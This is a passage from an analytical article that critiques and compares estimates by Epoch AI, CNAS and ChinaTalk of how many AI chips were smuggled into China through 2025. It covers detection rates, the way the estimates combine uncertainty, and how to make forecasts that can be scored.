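Discounts on the smaller cases may explain some of the remaining gap. The detection rate may explain the rest. Elsewhere in the model Epoch AI uses lognormal distributions, in which an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. The median of a lognormal is the square root of the product of the two ends of its interval:

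√(10 × 60) ≈ 24.5

√(10 × 80) ≈ 28.3

The note gives a median of exactly 24.5%, so its three numbers appear to come from one distribution. This suggests that the model used a range of 10% to 60%. But a range of 10% to 80% would have a median of 28.3%, which would lower the simplified diversion total to about 540,000. That is very close to the published figure, which suggests that the model used the wider range. Readers could confirm the range from the model's code, but Epoch AI links to the code for two earlier smuggling models and not to its own.

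Later versions of the estimate don't settle the question either. Epoch AI added the smuggling estimate to its chip ownership data on 30 April, according to its *Changelog* (2026). In late November, its list of geopolitical research still gave the total as 660,000, so the total doesn't reflect the autumn's news about Megaspeed.

The full model includes only about half of Megaspeed's missing chips, so rejecting the allegation would change its estimate less than the simplified version's. By the arithmetic above, the diversion median would fall from 530,000 to roughly 380,000.

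### Where the 25% comes from

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI drew on research into other offences, which put detection rates at 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that drug smuggling is a worse comparison, because an investigator who catches a chip smuggler can go back through years of invoices and find earlier shipments. That is a sensible reason to set the rate above the share of drugs that police seize, but it doesn't establish whether the rate should be 15% or 50%.

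Two independent lists of smuggled chips would give a better estimate of the detection rate. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and checking what fraction of a second catch has marks. Similarly, if reporters drew a random sample of 20 racks of banned chips from Chinese loan records and found that 5 had come through schemes already named in an indictment or a news investigation, the detection rate would be about 25%.

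The second list has to be independent of the first. Reuters' search of the loan registry would not qualify, because it began with companies linked to Alice Huang and so was bound to find hardware connected to a known case. Using it would make the detection rate look too high and the total too low.

### Counting dealers instead

The resale half of the model is based on an earlier model by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval from under 20,000 to almost 800,000.

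Most of that comes from multiplying the number of dealers by their sales. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers advertising banned chips. CNAS assumed that the true number could be half or double that, which gave a range of 38 to 150. It assumed that each sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The middle of each range, on the same logarithmic scale as before, is about 75 dealers and 130 chips:

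75 × 130 × 12 ≈ 117,000 chips a year

CNAS also gave a 20% chance that a second route existed alongside the dealers, in which cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia order chips openly and send some of them on to China. It assumed one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. The allegations against Megaspeed, which became public four months later, describe much the same method. If all 50,000 missing chips went to China, they would make up 37% of Megaspeed's imports.

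The sales per dealer are the weak point. When CNAS averaged the news reports, it got only about 200 chips per dealer per year:

70 × 200 = 14,000 chips a year

The published median is ten times higher. CNAS had reason to go above the average, because reporters had documented single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and larger professional smugglers may have avoided the press. But most of the 140,000 therefore comes from a judgement about how many big dealers exist, and very little from observed sales.

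CNAS also searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. It calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers gain by looking well supplied, and several could be advertising stock held by the same wholesaler.

Epoch AI used both of CNAS's ranges for 2024, converting 17 to 1,000 chips a month into 204 to 12,000 a year. For 2025 it widened the range for the number of dealers to between 20 and 200. It also allowed for sales at a rate of up to 40,000 chips a year while Washington was blocking the H20, because the Financial Times had reported that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold about $400 million worth of chips in that period. It then divided the result by 82%, its median for the share of smuggled chips that pass through dealers. The resale half came to about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

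### How the two halves became one range

The diversion half has a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. When Epoch AI combined the halves, with more weight on diversion, it got an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million, whose lower bound is higher than that of either half. The combined median, 660,000, is closer to the resale half's median, although that half had less weight.

Both oddities come from averaging random draws. Suppose each half has an equal chance of giving 300,000, 600,000 or 1.2 million. Pairing every result from one half with every result from the other, and averaging each pair, gives nine totals (in thousands):

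300, 450, 450, 600, 750, 750, 900, 900, 1,200

Averaging the two halves raises the median to 750,000, although each half had a median of 600,000. It also makes an extreme result much rarer, because both halves must be extreme in the same direction. Each half was at one end of its range or the other two-thirds of the time, while the average is there only two times in nine.

The narrowing is justified if the errors in the two halves are unrelated. Epoch AI seems to have treated them that way. Averaging independent draws from two lognormals that match the published halves, with equal weights, gives approximately 290,000 to 1.6 million, which is the published interval. If the errors instead moved together completely, the ends of the two ranges would simply average:

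(180,000 + 230,000) ÷ 2 = 205,000

(1.6 million + 2.3 million) ÷ 2 = 1.95 million

The median would be about 615,000.

The truth probably lies between these possibilities. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, but they come to only about 9,000 H100e. A more serious link is that converting either half into H100e requires Epoch AI to guess which chips the smugglers moved. If it has overestimated the share of Blackwells, both halves are too high.

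Epoch AI handled the same problem inside the resale half by giving all dealers' sales a common market-wide shock plus individual variation. Fully independent sales would have made the total look far too certain, because high and low draws would cancel out, while a single draw shared by all dealers would have made the range unrealistically wide. Epoch AI could have linked the two halves in a similar way.

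### Three estimates from one family

ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e through 2025 came out in the weeks between the Supermicro indictment and Epoch AI's report. It adds a new simulation for 2025 to CNAS's 140,000 for 2024. The table shows medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. The CNAS column uses the output of CNAS's code as Epoch AI reports it, which differs slightly from the rounded 140,000.

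| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | taken from CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, chips | none | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2025, H100e | none | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Through 2025, H100e | none | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

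ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's chips as one H100e, reasoning that smugglers would choose the best chips available. About a third of the chips in CNAS's mix were older and slower, so the full mix comes to only 103,000 H100e. Using that figure would lower ChinaTalk's total to 415,000.

Nearly half of the difference between the ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates also comes from which chips they assume. Epoch AI's total is 47% higher in H100e, but its chip count is only about 23% higher than the combined CNAS and ChinaTalk count. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed a roughly even split between Blackwells and older chips, because the Financial Times found the B200 widely available and most of Megaspeed's missing chips seem to be Blackwells.

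Readers can easily confuse a count of chips with a count of H100 equivalents (H100e). *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an unnamed estimate, without a range, that "over 450,000 advanced AI chips" were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. That could be Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips. It could equally be ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 H100e mislabeled as chips, in which case the number of chips should have been about 378,000.

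The three medians are within a factor of about two of each other after adjusting for the years covered, but this is only limited confirmation because the estimates share sources. ChinaTalk adopted CNAS's result for 2024, Epoch AI adopted CNAS's figures for dealers and their sales, and all three depend on the same few newspaper investigations. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI also both used the Supermicro case and the Financial Times report. The people who built the two earlier models gave Epoch AI feedback on its work, which is good practice but makes the results more likely to agree.

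Averaging the three would therefore give a range that is too narrow. If several estimates are equally uncertain, the uncertainty of their average is:

uncertainty of the average = uncertainty of one × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of estimates and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose each of three estimates has a median of 600,000 and a 90% interval from 200,000 to 1.8 million. The interval is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, since each end differs from the median by a factor of three.

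| Correlation | 90% interval for the average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 320,000–1.13 million |
| 0.7 | 225,000–1.60 million |
| 1 | 200,000–1.80 million |

If the correlation is 0.7, which is a plausible guess for models that share this much, adding the second and third estimates barely narrows the range.

The gap in Malaysian trade statistics that Juniewicz found is more useful as a check, since none of the three models uses it. But the gap could represent at most roughly 180,000 H100e, which is consistent with all three totals, so it can't help an analyst choose between them.

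### Leaving out one camp at a time

An analyst can measure how much an estimate depends on an interested party by recalculating it without anything that party supplied. The next table shows the results for the simplified version, with accuracy kept at 80% and detection at 25%.

| What is left out | Who supplied it, and their interest | Allegations left (H100e) | Simplified total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
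| Nothing | | 282,000 | 902,000 |
| Six criminal cases | US and Singaporean prosecutors, who gain if a scheme looks large | 122,000 | 390,000 |
| Megaspeed's missing chips | Bloomberg, which gains from a striking story, using a count by Nvidia | 171,000 | 547,000 |
| Claims by dealers in China | Dealers, who gain by looking well supplied | 273,000 | 873,000 |
| Nvidia's count of the chips it located | Nvidia, which gains if few chips are missing | up to about 409,000 | up to about 1.3 million |

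The dealers' boasts hardly matter to the diversion half. Prosecutors matter most, because of Supermicro.

Excluding Nvidia's evidence raises the total. The 50,000 missing chips are Megaspeed's 136,000 imports minus the 86,000 that Nvidia said it had located, so people who cite the missing chips as evidence against Nvidia are relying on Nvidia's word for the rest. An analyst who rejected all of Nvidia's evidence couldn't subtract the 86,000. The last row shows the extreme case, in which all 136,000 chips went to China and half were Blackwells. That is very unlikely, because Megaspeed kept many of its chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and others.

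A big change after removing a camp shows that the estimate depends on that camp, not that the camp is wrong. The detection rate should also change when a camp is removed. If prosecutors and journalists together find 25% of smuggled compute, journalists alone must find less. If journalists find 12%, the total without the criminal cases is about 813,000 H100e, which is close to the original estimate, instead of the 390,000 that the 25% rate gives.

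Excluding both Supermicro and Megaspeed lowers the simplified diversion total to about 96,000 H100e. The resale half uses neither case and still gives 700,000, but it depends on CNAS's guess about big dealers' sales. So to claim that smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of H100e, an analyst has to accept the prosecutors' account of Supermicro, the missing chips at Megaspeed, or CNAS's guess. Any one of them would probably be enough, which makes the claim more reliable than any particular median.

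### The full procedure

The same steps work for other channels, and for American as well as Chinese claims.

1. Fix the definition before looking at any numbers. It needs a unit, a date, and a rule about whether chips count by location, owner or user. Epoch AI's 660,000 covers chips physically moved into China through 2025, so someone who wants a total for December 2026 has to add a year of smuggling, and someone who wants all the compute Chinese labs use has to add remote access.

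2. Estimate each channel separately, then add them. The medians can simply be summed as an approximation, but the ranges need more care. ChinaTalk's national interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e is almost exactly what one gets by adding up the low ends of its four channels and then the high ends. That would be a true 90% interval only if all four channels were wrong in the same direction at once. If their errors were unrelated, the interval would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. Since the channels share some conversion factors, the right answer lies between, and ChinaTalk's choice is on the cautious side.

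3. Write down where each input came from and what its supplier gains from a high or a low figure. This includes think tanks. CNAS used its smuggling estimate to argue for a larger budget for the Bureau of Industry and Security, calculating that fines on 2,100 H100s a year, under 2% of the chips it thought smugglers had moved, would cover the increase. It also volunteered that its method probably understates how hard smuggling is, because it modelled how schemes could succeed and not how they could fail. Both facts belong in the record, and both suggest that CNAS's estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

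4. Recalculate without each camp's inputs, adjusting the detection rate where the camp was one of the detectors. Publish all the answers. If a single disputed case moves the total by hundreds of thousands, readers should see the total with and without it.

5. Widen the range for shared sources. For smuggling through 2025, a range of roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million H100e, with a median a little above 600,000, is easier to defend than Epoch AI's 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses the same evidence and assumes that the errors in the two halves are mostly shared.

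6. Publish predictions that somebody can score.

The last step, which analysts skip most often, is to make a prediction that can be checked. This is difficult because the true total may never become public. CNAS (2023) simulated two large-scale smuggling routes, and Epoch AI credits it with correctly expecting smuggling to grow, but almost any outcome would have fit that prediction. A useful prediction concerns something that will become public by a certain date. For example, an analyst could give a probability that the census Megaspeed has promised will locate at least 130,000 chips, or that a court will convict somebody in the Supermicro case before the end of 2027.

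The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Ranges are easier to score, since about nine in ten of an analyst's 90% intervals should contain the true value.

Predicting how many new smuggling allegations will appear could help test the detection rate. If only 10% of the compute smuggled in 2024 and 2025 had come to light by April 2026, new allegations about those years should keep appearing, whereas there should be few if 80% had. An analyst who believes in the low rate could predict at least 100,000 H100e of new allegations about those two years by the end of 2028. Alice Huang's reported 240,000 chips may already be enough to meet that threshold, depending on when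 they moved and how many were Megaspeed's. A long period without new allegations would be only weak evidence against the low rate, because well-hidden schemes can stay hidden.

Analysts should also publish their mistakes. In April 2026, Epoch AI disclosed that it had overestimated the world's compute by around 1 million H100e because it had failed to subtract the cloud company Oracle's chips from a catch-all category. The error was larger than its median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China through 2025.
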